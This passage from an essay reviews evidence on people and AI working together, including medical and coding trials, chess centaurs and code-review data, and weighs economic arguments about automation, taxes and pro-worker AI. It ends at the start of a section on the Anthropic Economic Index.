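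Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review were not language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers. Uplift was +0.53, and the comparison with the better of person and AI was −0.35. The drop from −0.23 in the 2024 review may not reflect a real change, since the intervals overlap and the newer figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

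Only 54 of the 451 experiments on AI assistance in the new analysis measured the AI alone, whereas the leading benchmarks measure the AI alone and leave out the team. The experiments show that people do better with AI, and the benchmarks show that AI often does better than people, but neither set of results is enough by itself to tell whether the two should work together.

The new analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably includes few experiments with this year's models. The results also vary widely, and more than 90 per cent of the variation reflects differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across studies that also differ in other ways.

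### Doctors with and without GPT-4

Medicine has some of the few trials that compare a professional, an AI and the two together. In one, published by Ethan Goh and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases and explained their diagnoses. Doctors with GPT-4 and their usual reference sources had a median score of 76 per cent. Those with only the usual sources had 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it.

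The doctors with GPT-4 could have gained most of those 16 points by copying its answers, so they must often have ignored it or asked it the wrong things. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because the researchers gave GPT-4 the complete case and a carefully prepared prompt, while the doctors wrote their own prompts. In a clinic, someone first has to examine the patient and decide which facts belong in the file. Members of the public did badly at a similar step when Bean and colleagues had them describe symptoms to a chatbot.

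In a second trial by Goh's group, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 92 doctors answered questions about how to manage patients' care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The scores of doctors with GPT-4 did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone. So GPT-4 produced uplift in managing patients but hardly any in diagnosis, and neither trial found synergy.

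These trials used a model from 2023, and doctors have since had time to learn how to work with AI. But the models have improved too, which makes it harder for a doctor using a model to do better than the model alone. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors add anything to a current model would have to test the doctors alone, the model alone, and the two together again.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

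Programming has more evidence from people doing their real jobs. Most of it measures how much AI improves their speed or output, but not what the AI would have produced alone.

In METR's best-known trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Fortune reports that the 16 participants expected AI to make them faster. Instead, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

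METR (2026) has since published a follow-up to this study, though people still cite the original result as if it described today's tools. The follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, and new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

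The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too.

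A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers keep out the tasks AI helps with most. In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38 per cent. If the developer keeps those last four tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure only the other six and find a saving of 10 per cent.

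*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis by the blogger TFD (2026), suggests that the missing tasks were indeed the valuable ones. It estimates a 6 per cent speedup overall and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit from AI. METR thinks its own estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. The measurements also had other problems. For example, some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and then couldn't say how long the task had taken.

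One way around the reluctance is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a program for training a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result. In this pilot, at least, a better model made people more productive. But the design can't show how either group would have done without AI, or whether the people were needed.

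### More code and a little more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing what people contribute once AI writes most of the code. It follows 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure of output was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues have accepted.

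By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of that increase would have happened without AI, or came from changes that affected all developers at once. To account for this, He and co-authors compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, which gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of starting to use AI of only 14 to 18 per cent, neither statistically significant, though these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

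Human reviewers did not keep up with the pull requests. The number per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Yet the share of changes that the company reversed did not rise.

This could mean that much of the human review had added little, and that the company lost nothing by dropping it. Or the damage may take longer to appear, as it would if nobody on the staff understood the code. Reversals include only mistakes that someone notices and decides to undo. We can't tell from the company's records which explanation is right, and the difference matters because, under the first, people were already adding little to the AI's work.

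Human review seems to have delayed work at many firms. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms and found that coding agents increased coding productivity but output did not rise to match. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so reviewers were evidently still finding things to object to.

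Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how far the gains reach. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, with similar developers a year earlier. Their estimates for developers who adopted every generation of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, shrink at each step towards a finished product:

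| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

More new apps also appeared in major app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people take time to find new ones.

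Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how badly one input can substitute for another. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that the two work only in fixed proportions. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's contribution, H is the human contribution and both start at 1. The exponent comes from 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If A doubles, output rises by 21 per cent. If A becomes unlimited, output still rises by only 26 per cent, because everything waits for people. If people also get through their part 50 per cent faster, the total gain is 89 per cent.

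In this example, a tool that helps people review and test code would be worth more than any further increase in the amount of code. That is a reason to build tools that assist people, but a solo coding benchmark doesn't measure this benefit. An employer could also look at the same numbers and decide to automate review next, since people can be essential to the present process without being better than AI at their part of it.

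### How long chess players could help computers

People who expect synergy to disappear often point to chess, where human-computer teams have the longest history. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov was better at calculating, but this mattered much less when both players had a computer to do it for them.

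The more famous example is a 2005 online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov's 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* recounts the win and concludes that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone. Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee retold the story in their book *The Second Machine Age*. A human-computer chess team is called a centaur, the same word used in "centaur evaluation".

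The amateurs' win came in one tournament with a small number of games, though popular versions tend to present it as a lasting truth about people and machines. The winners were amateurs at chess but very good at running chess programs and comparing their suggestions. Still, their win is evidence that synergy can survive after machines overtake people. In the same year Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer, beat the leading grandmaster Michael Adams by 5½ to ½.

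Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player. No single match shows when a human partner stopped helping, so any precise date is doubtful. The best evidence on whether people still help comes from correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think about each move. Nearly all games between the top players now end in draws. This doesn't prove that the people contribute nothing, but it suggests that the programs make very few mistakes for them to correct.

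### Whether synergy is a passing phase

According to the argument from chess, people help a machine while they can still catch some of its mistakes, but eventually they no longer can. In 1960, Licklider expected this to happen. In the yes/no example, too, people have less to add as the AI improves. When its accuracy rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the most a person can add falls from eight percentage points to less than one, and few people would have the skill to add anything.

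Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined an experiment in which people working with a language model had beaten both people alone and the model alone. They found that the gain probably came in part from people knowing answers that the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer and his co-authors expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks in software.

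If this is right, team evaluation might be useful for a few years in each field and then measure how much people worsen the AI's results. But it would be a mistake to extend the chess result to every job. In most work, unlike in chess, some relevant information is missing, the rules don't define success, and failure can hurt people.

A lawyer may know that the client is about to sell the business, or that the supplier has broken two earlier promises. If the brief leaves this out, a more capable model will draft a better-written contract that still doesn't suit the client. In terms of the yes/no example, the lawyer can correct mistakes that the AI would make however accurate it was on the written facts. Software has a similar gap between the written task and the real one. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes written by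 recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

A firm can narrow this gap by giving the model its emails, old contracts and coding standards. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can resolve bottlenecks unless technical or institutional knowledge defines the process. So the person's advantage depends on how much of the relevant knowledge remains unwritten, which differs between firms and can change without any improvement in the model.

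People also set the goal. Tests of an AI working alone usually start after a professional has decided what the client needs and written it down, so in that sense the AI never did the whole job alone. A more capable model might fill the gaps in a short brief better than GPT-5 did on GDPval, but if the client hasn't yet decided between a cheap contract and a safe one, there is no fixed answer for the model to guess.

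Making a person responsible for an AI's work doesn't necessarily improve the work. Someone may have to sign a contract and answer for it, which is a good reason to keep a lawyer involved even if the lawyer doesn't make the contract better. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a code change without reading it is responsible for the result but hasn't improved it.

But average accuracy can hide the value of a person who prevents disasters. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 contracts. Ninety-eight cost the firm £1,000 each and two cost £1 million each, for a total of about £2.1 million. A lawyer working with the AI catches both of the expensive mistakes but introduces some small ones, so the team makes 150 mistakes that cost £1,000 each, or £150,000 in total. The team is less accurate than the AI alone but saves the firm almost £2 million. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that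 take the cost of errors into account for this reason.

### How much better design could change

The other main reply is that most experiments tested poor ways of working together. Suppose the person who is 80 per cent accurate works with the AI that is 90 per cent accurate, and picks the right side in 60 per cent of their disagreements. The team scores 87.6 per cent, which is worse than the AI alone. An interface that showed the evidence behind each answer might raise that share to 80 per cent, and the team would then score 92.8 per cent, even if neither the person nor the AI became more accurate alone.

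*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 re-analysis of the 74 papers in the 2024 review, found that most of the experiments lacked ways to help participants learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. Synergy appeared higher in the experiments that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. This makes sense, since people can hardly learn when to trust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong. The result also suggests that short experiments underestimate what a team could do after months of practice.

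Explanations are less clearly useful. In the 2024 review, they made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found more uplift when the AI explained its answers, but not more synergy. An explanation might help people judge an answer or just persuade them to accept it. If the AI is usually right, either effect would raise their scores. Riedl and Weidmann object more generally that comparing average scores with and without AI cannot explain why synergy arises, so it gives designers little guidance.

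Dividing the work between a person and a model looks more promising than having the person check every answer. In drafting a contract, for example, a model could write the standard clauses while a lawyer handles the disputed ones. But this would automate much of the drafting, so a firm might need fewer lawyers even if its contracts improved.

Better design can add little when the AI is already very accurate. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the person would have to settle 96 per cent of disagreements correctly just to match the AI working alone, and even a perfect interface could add less than one percentage point. On such work, an accurate team evaluation will show that people lower the score, and an employer could use it to justify replacing them. Haupt and Brynjolfsson hope that such evaluations would steer AI away from automation, which is more realistic for work where people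 have information the model lacks or can stop a very expensive mistake.

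## Whether market incentives explain the push toward replacement

Even if every AI developer switched to benchmarks that test people and AI working together, businesses would still buy machines that lower their wage bills. Most economists who worry about AI replacing workers blame incentives like this. If they are right, most of the pressure to replace people would remain after the benchmarks changed.

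### Why businesses swap machines for tasks

For a manager, the simplest way to use a new machine is to let it take over one task. As Brynjolfsson points out, this avoids reorganizing the firm and makes it easy to compare results before and after. Labour is the biggest cost in almost every company's budget, and a firm can often cut costs more easily than it can find new customers. Many investors also like "scalable" businesses, which often means businesses that can grow without hiring.

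Brynjolfsson thinks that replacing workers within an existing business misses larger gains. Jeff Bezos could have put robot cashiers in bookshops and saved a little money, but Amazon changed how people find and buy books. Reinventing a business usually means retraining people, though, and a firm that pays for training may lose the trained staff to a competitor that didn't. Firms therefore have too little reason to invest in their workers' skills, even if the economy would benefit.

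### Taxes on people and on software

Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit. One employs a thousand people and the other employs nobody. Both may pay the same corporate tax, but the first also pays payroll taxes, and its workers pay tax on their wages.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate how far the US tax system favours machines over workers. According to MIT Sloan, they put the average tax on labour at 25 per cent over the last few decades. The rate on equipment, software and buildings fell from about 15 per cent in the 1990s to 5 per cent in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings' summary of the research, *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, gives a labour rate above 28.5 per cent.

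If we treat both taxes as simple markups, $100 of a worker's time costs a firm $125, and software priced at $110 before tax costs it $115.50. The firm saves $9.50 by buying the software, even though the software uses $10 more of the economy's resources than the worker. The firm would pay up to about $119 before tax for software that replaces the worker. A tool that assists the worker is also taxed at the low rate, but the firm still has to pay the tax on the worker who uses it.

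Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best possible one would raise employment by 4.02 per cent and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. But ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, rejects a similar comparison made in an MIT report and argues that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, the Tax Foundation objects that the case against self-checkout machines ignores the useful work cashiers can do after leaving the till.

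Even if the estimates are right, taxes probably explain little of the demand for cheap AI. In the example, the tax gap changes the firm's decision only if the software costs between $100 and $119. If a model can do the same work for $5, the firm will buy it with or without the tax gap.

### Weakening workers' bargaining power

A firm can also profit from automation that makes it less productive. In their paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to "rents", wages above what workers could earn elsewhere. Workers who are hard to replace can demand a share of a successful firm's profits, so managers gain by making them easier to replace. In a firm with a hostile union, managers may also want machines that improve their bargaining position.

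Firms can profit from replacing workers even when doing so makes society worse off. Suppose a team produces £1,000 of goods a day. Its workers earn £700 but could earn only £500 elsewhere, and shareholders keep £300. A machine that costs £500 a day can replace the team, but it produces only £900 of goods. Shareholders now keep £400, a gain of £100, while the workers lose £200 by moving to other jobs, so society is £100 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at work that pays high rents, meaning wages above what the workers could earn elsewhere. A benchmark that measured people and AI together wouldn't remove this motive, because a manager could see that the team did better work and still prefer the machine.

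### What developers sell and what they hope to build

If customers want to cut their wage bills, developers will sell them tools that do so. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the leading AI companies already have the skills and sales operations to market automation software to businesses, and might see tools that assist workers as a threat to those sales. Start-ups often build on the large companies' platforms and hope to sell their products, or themselves, to those companies. Tools that assist workers can also take years of investment, and workers may resist them if they have to learn new skills.

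These pressures could fade if assistance turned out to be more profitable, but the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) might persist. Acemoglu and colleagues describe it as an ideology that has gripped AI research, and a company that expects machines to surpass people within a few years has little reason to spend those years building tools that help people. Developers don't always describe their aims this way. In May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted "to build tools to augment and elevate people". The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who quotes the post, thinks this merely sounds better than admitting to a plan to automate almost all work.

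Acemoglu and colleagues don't mention benchmarks in their account of these causes. Brynjolfsson does in his conclusion, where he says replacing the Turing Test with "practical benchmarks" would be a good start. Kulveit's group notes in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) that economists usually explain the direction of technology by policy or the relative cost of labour and capital, and seldom examine leaderboards. Economists' omission of benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence that benchmarks don't matter.

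### Why only new tasks are reliably good for workers

Acemoglu and colleagues judge a technology by how it affects the value of expertise. Expertise has to be both useful and scarce to command high pay. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both keep people safe, but in the United States controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training.

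Their five kinds of technology affect workers differently:

| Kind of technology | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting: machines do their existing tasks better | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automation: machines take over workers' tasks | Falls | Falls |
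| New task-creating: people have new work to do | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do experts' tasks | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |

A simplified economy shows why the last column differs. Suppose customers spend the same amount on each of 100 tasks, and people do 60 of them, so labour receives 60 per cent of income. If a tool doubles workers' speed at one task, the price of that task halves, but customers still spend the same amount on it, so labour's share doesn't change. If machines take over ten of the 60 tasks, labour's share falls to 50 per cent. Bringing it back to 60 per cent would take 25 new tasks for people, who would then do 75 of 125 tasks.

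Labour's share of the American economy rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite plenty of automation. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute most of this resilience to new tasks. In manufacturing, labour's share of value added then fell from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016. After 1980, much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, while automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers. New tasks can therefore raise workers' total income without helping the people whose tasks were automated.

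"Unambiguously" therefore seems too strong, even for this category. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were in logistics and paid little because people could learn the skills quickly. A new task also helps workers only if people do it, and a capable AI model might do the new task too.

How an employer uses a tool matters too. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology, but say that the assistant supports workers' independence and the app reduces it. A benchmark that tested only the underlying model couldn't predict which kind of product an employer would make with it.

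### Whether AI is still too unreliable to work alone

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement in most expert work, because it is unreliable. One of their examples is an AI-run vending machine that gave away PlayStations and stocked live fish. They argue that a tool has to be nearly flawless to work alone, but can help by advising an expert even if it makes mistakes.

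They published this in February 2026, and later evidence supports only part of it. No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in November, but Epoch had already partly automated its chart-making. The software company that He and colleagues studied accepted more code without human review, and the share of changes it later reversed did not rise. AI is already reliable enough to do many limited tasks alone, but not yet most whole jobs that depend on judgement.

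The premise was also too strict from the start, because people make mistakes as well. A firm that cares only about cost will use AI alone if

a + eL < p + fL

where a and p are the costs of having the AI or a person do the task, e and f are their chances of making a mistake, and L is what a mistake costs. Suppose a contract costs £5 with AI and £400 with a lawyer, and the AI makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of contracts and the lawyer in 5 per cent. The AI is cheaper unless a mistake costs more than 395 / 0.05 = £7,900. Unreliability protects the lawyer's work on expensive deals, but a firm could hand over its routine contracts while the AI still made twice as many mistakes.

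### Gans's paradox and the missing market failure

Gans finds a paradox in the definition of pro-worker AI. It is supposed to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because few people have it. People who could read and write did very well when few others could. Mass education reduced their advantage, yet nobody calls mass education bad for workers.

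The best reply is that demand for a skill can grow faster than the number of people who have it. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 of them, with median earnings of $113,000. This resolves the paradox for new tasks, but Gans's objection still applies to tools that spread existing expertise. If AI helps nurses make diagnoses that once needed a doctor, it may raise nurses' pay and lower doctors', so whether the tool is pro-worker depends on whose pay is counted.

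Gans also asks which market failure makes firms build the wrong kind of AI. Fossil fuels were a problem because their price left out the cost of pollution, and Gans sees no equally clear omission in the case of AI. He grants that Acemoglu and colleagues spend some time on the question, but thinks their policies don't follow from an identified bias. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that government planners lack the knowledge to pick winning technologies or foresee their long-run effects.

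Two recent theories offer an answer. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), the failure is lost demand. When a firm automates a task, the displaced worker has less to spend, and all firms lose sales. If there are N firms and they lose sales worth ℓ in total, the firm that automated bears only ℓ/N of the loss. A tax can make it take account of the rest:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Suppose one firm's automation leads to £100 of lost sales, shared equally among ten firms. The firm loses only £10 of those sales, so it will automate if doing so saves it £30, even though the ten firms together end up £70 worse off. A £90 tax, equal to the other nine firms' losses, would stop it. More productive AI makes this distortion larger because each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals, though none gains market share if they all automate equally.

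*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes an economy that can settle into either widespread augmentation or widespread automation. Augmentation supports a larger market, and under the theory's conditions every existing firm earns more with it. But once other firms have automated and the market has shrunk, each firm does best to automate too, and no single firm can move the economy out of widespread automation by changing its own plans.

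Both theories name a market failure, as Gans demands, but neither shows that the failure is large. If displaced workers quickly find jobs at similar pay, for example, they keep spending and firms lose few sales. The theories also don't answer AEI's objection about knowledge, although a tax on automation would at least spare officials from choosing which AI products to support.

### Whether any technology is pro-worker by itself

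Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that the effect on workers depends on the economy, not the technology. Cash machines automated part of a bank teller's job, but they helped teller employment by increasing demand for branches. The iPhone wasn't designed to imitate tellers, but it made mobile banking possible, which reduced the need for branches and lowered teller employment. AEI also cites cash machines as an example of automation that created work, but doesn't mention the iPhone.

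Fertilizer makes farmland more productive without taking over a farm worker's tasks. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, however, so farms need fewer workers. A standard formula shows what this depends on. Suppose a technology multiplies output per worker by g, and the price falls in proportion. The number of workers needed changes by a factor of

g^(ε − 1)

where ε measures how strongly sales respond to price. If output per worker doubles and ε is 0.5, the industry needs about 29 per cent fewer workers. If ε is 1.5, it needs about 41 per cent more. The formula gives the same answer whether output per worker rose because a machine took over part of the job or because a tool made people faster.

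The best reply is that someone who designs or buys AI usually chooses between tools for the same job, and demand is much the same whichever tool they choose. An airline might choose between the maintenance system for "any kid with a screwdriver" and one that Acemoglu and colleagues imagine, which helps certified mechanics make harder repairs. Total employment might rise or fall with either, but only the second still needs the mechanics' training. Tadepalli's argument does limit what a benchmark can show, though. A team evaluation can show that mechanics do better work with a tool, but not that airlines will employ more of them.

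Tadepalli also divides the nine policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose into those that try to change the technology, such as research grants and prizes, and those that try to change incentives, such as equal taxes on labour and software. He considers the incentive policies coherent but would call them redistribution. That description is too narrow for equal taxes, which would also affect which tools firms buy.

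### Displacement as a source of growth

ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (August 2026) defends replacement itself. If fewer electricians can install the same amount of cable, the others can do different work and the economy produces more. Tractors raised living standards this way. ITIF adds that many jobs are exhausting or dull and that people would be better off if machines did more of them.

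ITIF also cites official figures showing that about 66 per cent of American workers who lost jobs they had held for at least three years were working again when surveyed. Among those aged 25 to 54, the share was 74.5 per cent. Most of those who found full-time work earned at least as much as before.

These figures show that displacement needn't end a career, but they are less encouraging when all displaced workers are counted. Even if everyone who found work had found it full-time, and 60 per cent of them had matched their old pay, only about 40 per cent of all displaced workers would have matched it. The figures also cover ordinary job losses, so they can't show what would happen if AI reduced demand for many kinds of office work at once.

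Acemoglu and colleagues would accept much of ITIF's history. They say automation is neither immoral nor intrinsically undesirable, and agree that it lowers costs. They disagree with ITIF about whether enough new work for people will appear without help. Past growth absorbed displaced workers partly because the new work needed people, so the tractor's success is only limited evidence about AI, which might do the new work too.

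### When automating one person's task helps another

In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb more directly question the critics' claim about benchmarks, that using human performance as the target for AI leads to fewer opportunities and more inequality. They argue that automating a scarce skill can open a job to people who lack it.

In one model, a job has two tasks that the firm needs in equal amounts. Only skilled workers can do the first well, while anyone can do the second. Having a skilled worker do both is normally cheapest, because splitting the job between people wastes effort. If AI takes over the skilled task, unskilled workers can do the rest.

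In a simple example, one skilled and two unskilled workers each have two hours to work. A job is worth £100 and consists of two one-hour tasks, one of which requires skill. The skilled worker can complete one job and earn up to £100, while the others earn £50 each elsewhere. AI can now do the skilled task for £40 per job. Each worker could then spend both hours on the other task and complete two jobs, but splitting the tasks between worker and AI reduces this by 30 per cent, to 1.4 jobs. After paying for the AI, each worker earns 1.4 × £60 = £84. The skilled worker loses £16 and the other two gain £34 each, so total earnings rise from £200 to £252. If there were no unskilled workers, the same AI would only reduce the skilled worker's earnings.

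London taxi drivers used to study for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Digital maps now let anyone with a phone find their way. Drivers' wages fell, but far more people could do the work. Agrawal and colleagues argue that computers and the internet, by contrast, mostly did things people couldn't, but increased inequality because educated workers benefited most. So a developer who avoided copying human skills wouldn't necessarily help the workers who most need help.

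The best reply is that the argument only works if people still do the other task. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that driverless cars can do the driving as well as the navigation. Likewise, an agent that produces a finished contract writes both the difficult clauses and the routine ones. The argument is therefore a good defence of an AI model that does one scarce part of a job, but a weaker one of agents compared on benchmarks like GDPval, where the model delivers the finished work. Agrawal and colleagues also admit that the owners of AI might capture the gains, which would leave even the newcomers no better off.

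### An economy where AI can only assist

A developer that cares about workers might conclude that AI should only assist them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares AI that can work autonomously with AI that can only give advice. In its model, people solve a problem if they know enough for its difficulty. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and take problems they can't solve to experts, as a junior lawyer takes an awkward clause to a partner. Autonomous AI can do either job, while assist-only AI can only answer a person's questions.

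| | AI that can work autonomously | AI that can only assist |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | Higher | Lower |
| Least knowledgeable people | Gain only if the AI is good enough | Gain more than with autonomous AI |
| Most knowledgeable people | Gain | May gain or lose, and earn less than with autonomous AI |

Output is lower with AI that can only assist people than with autonomous AI, because some computing power sits idle when nobody has a question for it. But this spare capacity also makes the AI's advice free, so the least knowledgeable people keep more of the benefit. They also don't have to compete with the AI for routine work. Experts do better with autonomous AI because it can do the work of junior staff cheaply.

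The result for experts depends on the AI knowing less than the best people do. If it knows as much, experts lose from its arrival. The model gives good reason to think that autonomy brings a trade-off between output and equality, but it doesn't include an estimate of how large that trade-off is.

Changing benchmarks would not produce the assist-only economy. A model that learned to be an excellent assistant could still work alone, and an employer could use it that way. The distribution in the right-hand column would require a government to restrict autonomous AI, or developers to build systems that can't work autonomously.

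Team evaluations are also an uncertain guide to wages. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *The Turing Valley*, show that the gap between a team's performance and the AI's performance alone need not rise and fall with the value of an extra hour of human work. Suppose an AI passes the problems it can't solve to a lawyer, who wastes hours on some that she can't solve either. If the AI improves enough to solve more of the problems she can't, she can spend more time on the ones she can. The team's lead over the AI may then shrink while an hour of her time becomes more valuable.

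### Where benchmarks rank among the causes

Automation can happen without benchmarks. In the nineteenth century Almon Strowger, an undertaker, reportedly suspected a telephone operator of diverting his calls to her husband, a competitor. He invented an automatic switch, and telephone operating, which once employed more than 200,000 Americans, has almost disappeared as a job. American manufacturers also automated heavily for decades before there were benchmarks for language models. Wage costs and the pursuit of AGI would give today's developers ample reason to aim at replacing workers even without benchmarks, so there is little support for treating benchmarks as an independent cause.

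Benchmarks are partly a result of market incentives, since developers often choose tests that suit their plans. But scores also affect how other companies train their models, and they make replacement easier to sell. Comparing the score of a model working alone with a human baseline gives Brynjolfsson's manager roughly the information he wants before giving a person's task to a machine. The manager can look up that comparison for free, but finding out how much the same model would help the existing staff usually means running a trial.

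Difficulty in estimating the gains from assistance matters most when the two options are close in value. Suppose a firm could gain £100,000 a year by replacing some staff with AI, or £110,000 by keeping them and giving them a good assistant. If it can estimate only the first figure, it may choose replacement and lose £10,000. Developers also have less reason to improve assistance if buyers can't recognize the improvement. This is the kind of market failure Gans asks for, and better benchmarks could reduce it without changing taxes or managers' motives.

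They would have much less effect if replacement were worth £300,000. If a trial showed that the assistant was worth only £60,000, an undecided firm might replace its staff sooner. Better information helps workers only where keeping them is more profitable or where the employer values something besides profit.

Benchmarks therefore seem mainly to strengthen pressures that already exist. Among those pressures, the wish to save on wages probably matters most, because it affects almost every customer and is far older than AI. The pursuit of AGI comes next, since it gives the leading developers a reason to build autonomous systems even before customers ask for them. Taxes and the wish to weaken workers' bargaining power matter in fewer cases. This ranking is a judgement based on the arguments and history, as no study has measured how much each cause contributes.

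## What developers have built and how people use it

If solo benchmarks add to the pressure to replace people, they should have some visible effect on the products developers sell and how customers use them. The best evidence would come from comparing similar occupations with and without an early benchmark. It would support the critics if developers went on to sell agents that take over the benchmarked work, but only assistants for the rest. It would weaken the critics' case if developers invested in assistance without a benchmark to reward it, or if people handed over work just as quickly in fields without benchmarks.

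A rise in automation over time doesn't show that benchmarks caused it, because people delegate more to a model as it makes fewer mistakes, whichever tests its developer used. Programming has both the most benchmarks and the most capable agents, but that doesn't show benchmarks were the cause either. Programming also has a large market and work that programs can check, so it would probably have got agents early anyway.

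### How Anthropic sorts conversations

One of the few public records that separates automation from augmentation is the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company has published since February 2025. Recent editions through March 2026 each drew on a million conversations with Claude in the chat app and a million records from the programming interface (API), through which businesses build Claude into their own software. Claude itself reads the anonymized transcripts and sorts them. Anthropic (2026) describes five types of interaction in *Economic primitives*, the January edition:

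| Type | What happens | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude does the task and the user gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude work on the task together over several rounds | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
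| Validation | The user asks for comments on their own work | Augmentation |

A lawyer who asks for a contract and takes the result has automated the drafting, while one who pastes in her own draft and asks what is wrong with it has augmented her drafting. The distinction is much less clear between a feedback loop, which counts as automation, and task iteration, which counts as augmentation. Asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual is a feedback loop, though many people would call it working together.

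### The shares since January 2025

In chat, augmentation has led in every sample below except August 2025:

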